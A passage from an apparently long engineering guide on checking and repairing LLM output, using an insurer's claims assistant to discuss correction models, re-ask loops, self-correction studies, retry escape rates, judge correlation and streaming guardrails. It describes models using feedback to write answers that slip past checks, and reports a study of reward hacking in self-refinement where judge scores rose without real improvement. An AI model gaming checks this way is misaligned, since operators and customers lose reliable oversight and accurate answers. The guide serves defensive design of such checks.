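To use the feature, the developer sets `correction` to true and connects a language model. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the September 2024 preview supports only two versions of GPT-4o, and the customer must deploy the model. The answer can be no longer than 7,500 characters, and the *Quickstart* warns that correction takes longer and costs extra.

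The response contains the verdict on the original answer, the ungrounded text and the corrected text. The last field is named "correction Text" in the quickstart but "corrected Text" in Microsoft's main guide, so a developer should check the name in a real response. In the sample response, the verdict is still "ungrounded" after a successful correction because it describes the original answer. The application therefore has to submit the corrected text for a second check before releasing it.

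In one of Microsoft's examples, the service changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane to match the source. If the application had retrieved the wrong patient's record, the correction would replace the right name with a wrong one, and the second check would pass it.

### Detecting and correcting in one pass

Azure's correction takes a separate model call. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to detect and correct errors in one step. A HAD model reads the task and the answer, then returns the type of error, the wrong words and a corrected answer. In one example, a user asks for three pre-trained language models and gets BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. The model marks TF-IDF, which is a formula for weighting words, and replaces it with RoBERTa.

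The researchers made HAD's training data by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct outputs, and used the originals as the corrections. They defined 11 types of error, including omission, which ordinary grounding checks miss. HAD can therefore learn to restore a missing detail, such as a deadline.

On a test set of 2,248 outputs, half of them with errors, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% for its corrections, compared with 62.9% for GPT-4o. The score is an F1 based on shared words, so it can be high even when a correction contains a serious mistake. If the right correction is "We pay up to €1,200 for baggage" and the model still writes €1,500, six of the seven words match and the score is 86%.

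HAD can also mark only one error per output, while the insurer's sentence has both a wrong amount and an unsupported reference to Anna Berger. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting an answer into smaller parts first. The 14-billion-parameter model also wrongly marked an error in about 14% of the correct outputs, and a system that applied its corrections automatically would edit those too. The model was trained on artificial errors. On FaithBench, a set of real summaries with errors, its balanced accuracy was 51.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

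Another risk in the TF-IDF example is that RoBERTa came from what the model had learned in training, because there was no source document. An insurer cannot accept a baggage limit produced that way, so it should require every replacement value to appear in the policy.

### When to edit, withhold or ask a person

An edit is safest when the error is confined to a few words and the source gives a single clear replacement. The wrong baggage limit meets both conditions if the source passages contain only one limit. Deletion suits only statements that the customer didn't ask for and doesn't need.

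Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, distinguish failures caused by missing or weakly relevant evidence from those where the model did not follow the evidence it had. Editing cannot help when the evidence is missing, so in the first case the application needs to search again or withhold the answer. In the second, it can edit the answer or ask the model for a new one.

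For the insurer, the rules might look like this:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The amount is wrong and the policy gives one limit | Correct the amount everywhere it appears |
| The answer adds an unsupported remark about a famous airline | Delete the remark |
| No passage mentions the type of item the customer lost | Search again, then withhold the answer if nothing turns up |
| Two current policy documents give different limits | Ask a member of staff |
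| The customer is disputing a rejected claim | Ask a member of staff |

A person should also decide when a mistake would be serious and the checks disagree, for example when the detector flags an answer but the verifier passes every claim. If the reader is a claims handler rather than a customer, the software can leave the text intact and mark the doubtful parts. *HallucinationHunter* offers both this option and deletion.

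Before release, an edited answer should go through all the checks again, including those for format and personal data, because a sentence copied from a claim note could bring Anna Berger's name back. The insurer should also keep the original answers and have staff compare a random sample of edited answers with them to see how often the edits remove correct information. A second grounding check will not detect such removals.

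## Re-asking the model after a failed check

Re-asking lets the model correct the whole answer, including parts that an edit to one field would leave wrong. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```text
request  = instructions + policy passages + customer's question
answer   = model(request)
previous = none

for attempt = 1 to max_attempts:
    errors = results of running every validator on answer
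    if errors is empty:          return answer
    if attempt = max_attempts:   break
    if errors = previous:        break
    previous = errors
    answer   = model(request + answer + errors)

return fallback
```

Every validator runs on every new answer, because a model that corrects the amount may also drop the quotation or break the JSON. The message should list all the errors at once, because hidden errors can use up the retries, as in Verma's trial. The request should also repeat the policy passages, which the model needs in order to find the right amount. For the insurer's answer, the error message might read:

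> The amount 1500 is not in the policy, which gives €1,200. The sentence also names another customer. Correct both and return the complete object.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, describes a loop with the same two stopping conditions. The program gives up when it reaches a limit or when the same error message comes back. It also keeps failed calls separate from failed checks, because there is no faulty answer to describe if the model never replied.

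Comparing the text of error messages can make a repeated error look like progress. The insurer's message includes the wrong amount, so if the model replaced 1500 with 1400, the message would change even though the error was the same. Comparing the error type and the field avoids this. Stopping at the first repeated error can also be premature. In Verma's trial, 142 of the 165 outputs that still had a code fence on the second attempt were followed by a valid output on a later attempt.

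### The loops in DSPy and Amazon Bedrock

DSPy, an open-source framework for building applications from several model calls, introduced a version of this loop called DSPy Assertions in 2023. A developer attached a condition and an error message to a step. When the condition failed, DSPy ran the step again with the failed output and the message added to the prompt. At the retry limit, an "assert" raised an error, while a "suggest" logged the failure and let the program continue. Later versions replaced both with modules that try a step up to a set number of times and return the highest-scoring result if none reaches the target score, so an application that must not release a failed answer has to check the result itself.

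AWS recommends a rewriting loop for answers that fail Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks. The application sends the model its original answer, the premises and claims that the service extracted, and the policy rules that the answer contradicts, then validates the rewritten answer. AWS suggests a limit of two to five rounds and advises handling the most serious finding first. An application that sends one finding per round, with a limit of two rounds, could stop before it reaches a third finding.

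AWS gives two different instructions for an answer that still fails the check after the last allowed retry. In its flow chart, AWS recommends returning the best answer with a warning, but in its table of outcomes, it recommends blocking an answer that contradicts the policy and showing a fallback message. Blocking is safer for a question about a baggage limit, because the customer may remember the wrong figure and ignore the warning.

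The loop can also include a question to the customer. If the customer has said that the same claim was made both 10 and 45 days after the loss, rewriting the answer can't settle which is right. If the customer gave no date, the application can ask for one, or the model can rewrite the answer to include the 30-day deadline. The rewrite is usually better because the customer gets a useful answer without another exchange. AWS's sample application has a timeout so that it continues if the customer doesn't reply.

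### Asking a model to find its own mistakes

A developer could skip the validators and just ask the model to review its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and common-sense questions. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. The table shows accuracy:

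| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With a perfect stopping signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Several earlier studies had reported that models improved their answers through self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a live application can't do. Without this signal, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

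Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a weak first prompt. In a writing task where the text had to include certain concepts, the original researchers' method raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 using seven calls. Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt and scored 81.8 with one call. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. If the same instruction keeps appearing in the insurer's error messages, it probably belongs in the original prompt.

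*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, reporting that self-correction works if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't hint that the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues had already tested two models under those conditions. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.5 points in mathematics and 1 point in common sense, a difference of two or three questions out of 200. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% in mathematics. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model, and all of these models are now old.

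Newer models are better at finding faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted small errors in 2,000 answers about programming, mathematics and logic. Some errors swapped one name or number for another, and others left out an essential detail. When asked only to improve the answer, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors. But every answer contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often the model would spoil a correct one. Spoiling correct answers was the main problem in the older tests, and it matters for any guardrail that raises false alarms.

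### What an outside check adds

In planning problems, a program can reliably check a proposed plan by working through it step by step and reporting the first impossible action. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that sends these reports back to a language model. Within 15 rounds, the loop produced correct plans for 82% of problems in Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and for 70% of delivery problems. Handschuh and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from about 12% to 82%, although the 12% may not come from the same set of problems.

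The loop succeeded only about 10% of the time on a version of Blocks World with disguised names, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan. But every plan it returned had passed the checking program, and so was correct according to that program's description of the problem. If a check never passes a bad answer, more attempts can waste time but cannot lead to the release of an error. This is true of a schema validator when the only concern is format, but not of a grounding check, which can pass an unsupported claim.

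#### How specific the message should be

Handschuh and colleagues measured how the wording of an error message affects repair. A model had to write a formal rule from a policy sentence, and some drafts contained a punctuation error. The researchers sent the same faulty drafts back with two different messages. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when it included the fix, which was to separate the items with semicolons instead of commas. In a larger trial with 12 policies, including the fix raised the number of repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. The samples are small, and the model was writing in an unfamiliar rule language, where a terse message is especially hard to interpret.

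Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern on more varied errors. They compared four levels of feedback, the weaker ones on samples of 400 answers. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model fixed:

| Model | No feedback | "There is an error" | What the error is | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

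The smaller model gained more at every level. One language model wrote the feedback and another judged the repairs. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the judge on the planted errors. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, but these figures are less reliable because human reviewers agreed with the judge much less on those cases.

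A validator should return the wrong value, the field, the relevant policy text and, if it can, the correction. A grounding check should return the unsupported span and the nearest policy sentence, which the model can use to revise its answer, because a score of 0.31 alone shows little more than that there is an error.

A specific message also does more damage when the check is wrong. If the policy passages include an out-of-date limit and the message gives it as the correction, the model will probably use it. Even a vague challenge can do harm. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models became less accurate when a user questioned their answers. The message could instead say that the amount doesn't appear in the passages and ask the model to correct the amount or quote the sentence that supports it, which lets the model defend a correct answer.

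### Why a model may repeat its mistake

Accurate feedback doesn't always lead a model to the correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer and, where available, the full solution to write feedback that didn't reveal the final answer. The tested models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering.

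All the models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. On a difficult mathematics competition, the best models remained 15 to 25 points below that level, although the competition has only 30 problems. The researchers classified the two Claude models' remaining errors on four of the tests. In 63% to 100% of these errors, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not follow it. Overconfidence, familiarity with the subject and the length of the reasoning did not explain the effect.

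Raising the temperature a little after each failure helped only slightly. Generating 25 answers at a higher temperature and discarding any the model had already given worked better. This may be because models tend to repeat rejected answers. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options even after the feedback had ruled them out.

Showing the model its failed answer may make a retry less likely to succeed. Isume, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt2Craft*, asked o4-mini to design objects such as chairs and toy trucks from a set of blocks and cylinders. Software checked the format, looked for overlapping parts, and tested each design in a physics simulation. On the first attempt, 63.4% of the designs passed. Retrying from scratch, with no mention of the failure, raised the pass rate to 85.0%, compared with 77.1% when the model was given the failed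 design and an explanation.

The comparison was uneven because a fresh retry could happen twice at any stage, while the version with feedback allowed one retry before the simulation and one after it. Most failures came from overlapping parts, and fresh retries had twice as many chances to fix those. Isume and colleagues also suspect that the model stayed close to its first design even when told to start again.

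Both studies suggest changing the method when the model repeats an error. If the insurer's assistant gives €1,500 twice, a third request could leave out the earlier answers and include only the instruction to copy the limit from the policy. Another option is to use a different model. Sending the same request again at temperature zero will usually produce the same answer.

### What retries do when the check makes mistakes

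Suppose the insurer's grounding check misses 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. The application releases the first answer that passes. Now take a question that the model always gets wrong, perhaps because it misreads a table in the policy. If the miss rate is *m*, then over *k* attempts

chance of releasing a bad answer = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

With one attempt, a bad answer gets through 20% of the time. This rises to 36% with two attempts, 49% with three and 59% with four, even though the check is no worse, because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

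Most questions are easier. For a question where each attempt is bad with probability *p*, and the check has a false-alarm rate of *f*,

chance that an attempt passes: *s* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

chance of releasing a bad answer = (*pm* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

chance of releasing a good answer = ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

Iyengar (2026) proves the formula for good answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, and the formula for bad answers follows in the same way. Both assume that attempts at the same question are independent and that the check has the same error rates on every attempt, regardless of its earlier decisions.

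Let the model always fail on 10% of questions, and fail 2% of the time on the rest. For 10,000 questions, the formulas give:

| Attempts allowed | Good answers released | Bad answers released | Withheld | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,938 | 236 | 1,826 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8,843 | 400 | 757 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 8,946 | 529 | 525 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 8,958 | 631 | 411 | 6.6% |
| No limit | 8,959 | 1,041 | 0 | 10.4% |

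With four attempts, the escape rate more than doubles. The share of questions answered also rises, from 82% to 96%, so a developer who tracked only that figure might think the loop was a success. With no limit on attempts, the escape rate approaches 11.8%, the rate the insurer would have with no check.

The first re-ask accounts for nearly all the benefit. It releases 905 more good answers and 164 more bad ones. The second adds 103 good and 129 bad, and the third adds 12 good and 102 bad. By then, the model has answered most of the easy questions, so those left are mainly ones it cannot answer.

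Real tests show a similar split between easy and hard questions. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B had an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have produced at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

#### When one more attempt is worthwhile

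With the same check, a retry lowers the escape rate only if the new answers are bad less often than the first ones. In the example, 11.8% of the first answers are bad, compared with 45% of the second, because many of the answers the check rejected were to hard questions.

Good feedback could change this by fixing answers the model would otherwise keep getting wrong. The feedback would have to fix about 76% of the rejected answers to hard questions to hold the escape rate at 2.9% with one re-ask. Gemini 3 Flash fixed more than 76% of planted errors at every level of feedback, but it fixed most of them without any feedback, so they were not the kind it would keep making. The insurer would need to test its model on its own hard questions.

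Whether re-asking is worthwhile also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the earlier threshold example, a wrong baggage limit cost €80 and a wrongly withheld answer €4. Without useful feedback, the first re-ask would save about €3,600 in staff time but cause about €13,100 in extra errors. It would save money overall only if a wrong answer cost less than about 5.5 times as much as a wrongly withheld one, and here it costs 20 times as much. If feedback fixed more than about 61% of the hard cases, the re-ask would save money even at the insurer's costs.

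Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same trade-off in programming. They generated up to 200 solutions for each task, accepted the first that passed ordinary tests, and used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. The share of accepted solutions with hidden errors rose with the number of attempts. When a hidden error was counted as four times as harmful as a correct solution was useful, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. With a large enough penalty for hidden errors, the best limit was zero attempts.

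In that experiment, the models got no feedback between attempts, and computing time cost nothing. The low limits came entirely from errors that the tests missed. Stroebl and colleagues also found that some weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many times they tried, because too many of the solutions that passed were wrong.

A check needs to be measured again when the model changes, even if the new model is stronger. On one programming benchmark, Iyengar found that GPT-4o produced fewer wrong solutions than Vicuna 7B, an early open model, but 31% of them passed the ordinary tests, compared with 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's. An insurer that changes its model should therefore set its retry limit again.

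### If the attempts are not independent

The 59% figure depends on the check deciding independently on each attempt. Suppose instead that a fixed rule always catches the error in 80% of the hard questions and always misses it in the other 20%. If the model repeats its answer, four attempts release bad answers to 20% of those questions, the same as one attempt.

Most checks fall in between. If a check catches every error in half of the hard questions and misses 40% of the errors in the other half, its average miss rate is still 20%, but a system that allows four attempts releases a bad answer 44% of the time. If questions differ only in their miss rate, and retries don't change that rate, the result lies between 20% and 59%.

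LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each assessed by eight judges, and a third were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one therefore gave almost no benefit. It raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls helped. Extra judges are worth paying for only if a trial shows that they catch different mistakes.

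Feedback can push the result above 59%, because the model can use it to write an answer that avoids what the check detects. If the assistant is told that its amount is unsupported, it might write "We will reimburse you according to your policy", which passes the baggage check but doesn't answer the question. If it is told to remove Anna Berger's name, it might write "another customer from your town", which a name detector would miss. The required-facts test from the previous section would catch the first answer but not the second.

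### When the score rises but the answer does not improve

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this effect with a judge's scores. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 graded each of 23 college application essays and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human readers graded the same essays under the same marking guide without knowing which round each came from.

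The judge's scores for the essays rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human readers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Seeing the same number of earlier versions as the writer led the judge to give inflated scores, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to those of the human readers.

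Essay quality is more subjective than a baggage limit, and the models tested are old, so the size of the effect may differ here. The insurer can easily guard against it by giving its judge only the passages, the question and the new answer, without the earlier attempts or the judge's own comments. Using a different model as the judge may also help, if it has different weaknesses.

Having a judge model choose between the old and new answers is also risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error only when it received feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the repaired answer with one that still contained the error, and chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time on real conversations. The judge seems to have given too much weight to style. After a re-ask, the application should test whether the original fault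 is gone rather than have a judge pick the better answer.

### How many re-asks to allow

The limit should depend on the check. A format validator makes almost no mistakes about format, so the main cost of another attempt is time. A grounding check can pass a wrong answer, so each attempt adds risk. For the insurer, reasonable starting points might be:

| Failure | Re-asks | If the answer still fails |
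|---|---|---|
| The JSON does not match the schema | Up to three, after code removes any fence | Show a standard message |
| The amount is not in the policy | One, with the relevant policy sentence | Withhold the answer and link to the policy |
| The grounding check finds an unsupported claim | One, if a trial shows that feedback fixes enough answers | Withhold the answer |
| The answer reveals another customer's details | None | Redact or withhold |
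| No passage covers the question | None, but search again | Pass the question to staff |
| The customer's statements conflict | None, but ask the customer once | Pass the question to staff |

A single limit on the total number of attempts should cover failures of every check. Otherwise, the model could make three attempts to fix an answer's format, one to fix its amount and one to fix its grounding, and the grounding check would run on far more attempts than the developer intended. The total limit also restricts how long the customer waits.

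Where the insurer allows more attempts, it can make the check stricter. To keep the chance of a bad release on a hard question at 20%, the miss rate per attempt must satisfy

*m* = 1 − 0.8^(1/*k*)

This gives 10.6% for two attempts and 5.4% for four. A stricter threshold also rejects more good answers, but a retry can make up for some of those rejections. Iyengar's method chose thresholds this way for programming tasks. It used no check with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. The test counted an unanswered task as a failure and penalized a wrong solution no more heavily, so an insurer should not copy the decision to skip the check.

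To find out whether its limit is right, the insurer should record which attempt each released answer passed on. Staff can then read a random sample of answers from each attempt and calculate an escape rate for each. If answers from the second attempt are wrong much more often than those from the first, the insurer should improve the error message, tighten the threshold for retries or stop re-asking for that type of failure. The difference would be hard to see in an overall escape rate, because most released answers pass on the first attempt.

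## Putting the checks together in a running service

For the insurance assistant, checks written in code should run before checks that need a model, and any change to the answer should send it back to the start:

1. Remove any code fence, parse the JSON and validate it against the schema.
2. Search the policy passages for the quotation and every amount. Compare policy and account numbers in the answer with the customer's own record.
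3. Run the name detector and the grounding check.
4. If a check fails, edit the answer, re-ask the model or withhold the answer, depending on the failure.
5. If the text has changed, return to step 1.
6. Release exactly the text that passed.

Step 5 needs a limit, because two repairs can undo each other. If redaction removes Anna Berger's name from a quoted claim note, a fix that restores the exact quotation brings the name back. One round of edits is enough, and the service should not release an answer that still fails.

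If a failure means withholding the answer, the application can stop at once. If it means re-asking, it should run the remaining checks first.

### What the checks cost in time and money

Some kinds of check take much longer than others. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small model that checks for personal data and harmful content in one pass, with fixed rules handling structured identifiers such as card numbers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) covers a different task, computer security, where fast detectors pick out suspicious events for a language model to review.

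| Check | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Security-event detectors | 0.011 ms | *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* |
| GLiNER Guard, compact versions | 19–20 ms | Minko and colleagues |
| LettuceDetect | 53–81 ms | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Probe on a second model | 60–198 ms | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety model | 744 ms | Minko and colleagues |
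| Language model reviewing a security alert | 0.9 s (flash-lite) or 6.1 s (Gemini 4) | *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* |

The tasks differ, so only the rough scale of the latencies is comparable. Model size alone does not explain the gaps, since an 8-billion-parameter safety model took 51 ms in the same test as WildGuard.

The two language models cost about $0.0008 and $0.009 per call. At those prices, checking 10,000 answers a day would cost the insurer $8 or $90, although its prompts would differ in length. False alarms cost far more, because a check that wrongly flags 10% of 9,500 good answers a day uses €3,800 of staff time at €4 per false alarm. A more accurate check is therefore usually worth a higher price per call.

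In the security system, only 85 of 422,509 daily events reached the language model. The insurer cannot filter its answers that way, because a cheap check can reject an answer but cannot clear it. Nearly every answer therefore needs the grounding check, and the order of the checks has little effect on the average delay. If the first check takes time *c*₁ and rejects a share *r*₁ of answers, and the second takes *c*₂, then

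average time = *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁) × *c*₂

Suppose a number search takes 1 ms and rejects 3% of answers, while a grounding check takes 81 ms and rejects 13%. Running the number search first takes 79.6 ms on average, compared with 81.9 ms for the reverse order. The better reasons to run code-based checks first are that malformed output never reaches a model and that the error messages are exact.

Running checks at the same time can also save less time than expected. Rathmayr and colleagues ran a span detector and a probe together on two graphics cards in one machine, and the pair took 1.33 times as long as the slower one should have taken alone. At that ratio, their largest probe and the larger LettuceDetect would take about 263 ms together, compared with 279 ms one after the other. With the smallest probe, the time would be about 108 ms instead of 141 ms.

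A service can also save money by running the expensive check on only some answers. The routing method in *HalluScan* (2026) sends about 40% of answers to a cheap detector, but the method's AUROC was about 0.634, compared with 0.688 for semantic entropy, one of the costlier methods. Rathmayr and colleagues tried sending only LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to their probe. This improved the ranking but lowered the best F1 by 0.026 to 0.042, because no single threshold suited the mixture of scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports only small gains from such a cascade, because the cheap models and the language models made mistakes on the same cases. At the insurer's prices, running the better check on every answer is simpler and probably cheaper overall.

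### Text that has already been shown

If a check fails halfway through a streamed answer, the software can clear the screen, but the customer has already read "€1,500".

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed responses at different speeds to compare three ways to prevent this. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 ms. The table applies the added delays they reported to a model that writes 40 tokens per second. The last row and the times to the first text are calculated from the same figures.

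| Method | First text appears | Answer complete | Can unchecked text appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold until complete, check once | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | No |
| Pause the model to check each chunk | 0.29 s | 4.58 s | No |
| Hold each chunk and check it while the model writes the next | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | No |
| Show everything at once, check in parallel | Immediately | 4.00 s | Yes |

The third method lets output start early with almost no extra delay, but only if checking a chunk takes less time than the model needs to write one, which is 250 ms here. The judge in NVIDIA's tutorial took 460 ms. If it checked 16 chunks one at a time, the last chunk would appear after about 7.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for a single check at the end.

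Partial text is also harder to judge. Suppose the model has written "You can claim up to €1,200" and is about to add the 30-day deadline. A strict grounding check might flag the fragment because the deadline is missing, while a lenient one would let users see it even though the deadline might never follow.

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues trained on unfinished responses, checks for harmful content, not grounding. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. On the researchers' own test set, three guards designed for complete responses wrongly flagged 45% to 59% of safe responses. A threshold chosen on complete responses may therefore fail badly on unfinished ones.

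Commercial services let developers choose between checking text before sending it and sending it immediately. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock by default holds chunks until it has scanned them. Its asynchronous mode sends them immediately, blocks only what follows a detection, and cannot mask personal data. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* also describes waiting for every check as the default, and warns that forbidden text may appear briefly with streaming. At 40 tokens per second, a judge that takes 460 ms would let about 18 tokens reach the screen before it finished, enough to show the wrong amount.

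Chunk boundaries can also hide personal data. For Bedrock agents, the default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters. If the assistant streamed its sentence as plain text, the first 50 characters would end with "as Anna", and "Berger" would arrive in the next chunk. A developer should test whether the detector reads the chunks together.

The insurer limits answers to 300 characters, which a model can write in a few seconds. Showing a progress message until the answer is complete is the best choice here, especially as most on-fail actions don't support streaming. Checking and releasing one sentence at a time makes more sense for a long policy summary.

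### When a check gives no verdict

A check can time out, crash or return something unreadable. If the surrounding code catches the error and carries on, the application releases the answer unchecked, perhaps without anyone having intended it. Handschuh and colleagues found two examples in systems built for a hackathon. One system recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the judge, and another recorded "clean" when the reply was not JSON.

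The application also needs its own time limit. Guardrails AI automatically retries failed model calls, and the delay between requests can grow to 60 seconds, much longer than a customer will wait.

Handschuh and colleagues propose a design called Fail-Safe Union, in which the application acts on the strictest verdict from any check. The developer ranks the possible verdicts by strictness. For a payment, these might be release, hold and block. A check that fails or gives an unreadable reply counts as "hold". Adding a check can therefore never make the outcome less strict. The system also records which check decided the outcome, so the person reviewing a held payment knows which check to examine.

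The design is wrong when both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, or when the stricter outcome does harm. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a withheld emergency call. If one of the insurer's customers is in hospital abroad and asks for the emergency number, a timeout must not block the reply, and the application should show the number from a fixed list. The design also assumes that a held reply goes to a person or a later step, and that the checks examine different things, though even then every check adds its own false alarms.

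For systems where holding every output during an outage would be too disruptive, Handschuh and colleagues describe a variant called a rule floor. If the model-based check is unavailable, the system uses the result of the code checks alone and records in the outcome that the model was unavailable.

The choice between releasing and withholding an unchecked answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Take 100 answers whose grounding check timed out, and suppose five are wrong. At the earlier costs of €80 for a wrong answer and €4 for a false alarm, releasing them all costs €400 and withholding them all costs €380. If the code checks have already reduced the number of wrong answers to three, releasing is cheaper, at €240 compared with €388. But timeouts may mostly affect long answers, which contain more claims and so more chances for error. If the check for other customers' data times out,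 the insurer should always withhold the answer.

A long outage would also overwhelm staff who can read only 300 answers a day. Customers whose answers are held should get a standard message and a link to the policy instead of waiting in a queue.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose the insurer has two grounding detectors, and each misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent and the application withholds an answer when either detector flags it, then

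missed = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

falsely flagged = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The table applies different assumptions to 10,000 answers, of which 500 are bad, at the same costs of €80 and €4:

| Arrangement | Bad answers released | Good answers flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 950 | €11,800 |
| Flag on either, independent errors | 20 | 1,805 | €8,820 |
| Flag only if both agree, independent errors | 180 | 95 | €14,780 |
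| Flag on either, identical errors | 100 | 950 | €11,800 |
| Flag on either, same misses but independent false alarms | 100 | 1,805 | €15,220 |

If the detectors miss exactly the same cases, the second catches nothing new. In the last row, it also makes the results worse because it still adds false alarms.

Real pairs fall between these extremes. If both detectors have miss rate *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then

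chance that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly LLM judges' errors correlate when they choose the better of two answers. Here is what their correlations would mean for two detectors that each miss 20%:

| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Bad answers both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model and small open-weight model | 0.07 | 5.1% |
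| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 10.4% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 10.7% |

The correlations come from a different task and cover every kind of error, so these are only rough guides. But they suggest that adding a second judge from another company may not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, yet all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Including small models made the errors less alike but did not always improve the result. A majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

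#### Judges that resemble the model they check

A judge can also share mistakes with the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) scored models against a judge's own answers to the same questions. When the judge and the model agreed on a wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

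If the insurer's assistant misreads a table in the policy, a judge from the same model family may make the same mistake. A miss rate measured on another model's errors would then be too low for this assistant. A judge from a different family is still the safer choice, but Hossain and colleagues' results show that this does not guarantee that the two models' errors are independent.

Răduță and colleagues describe the escape rate of a layered system as the product of the layers' miss rates. This holds only if the layers' misses are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that a judge's errors remain correlated with those of the model it checks.

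Checks work better together when they use different information. Handschuh and colleagues report results from a hackathon entry that screened invoices, taking the figures from the team's files without rerunning the tests. In a blind test on 600 invoices that should have been refused, the model alone paid 337 and the code checks alone paid 174. When the system followed the strictest verdict, it paid 29. If the errors had been independent, about 98 would have been paid, so each kind of check was catching much of what the other missed. After the team added more checks, the system paid none of another 300 bad invoices, but it held seven of 200 legitimate ones, compared with two for the model alone.

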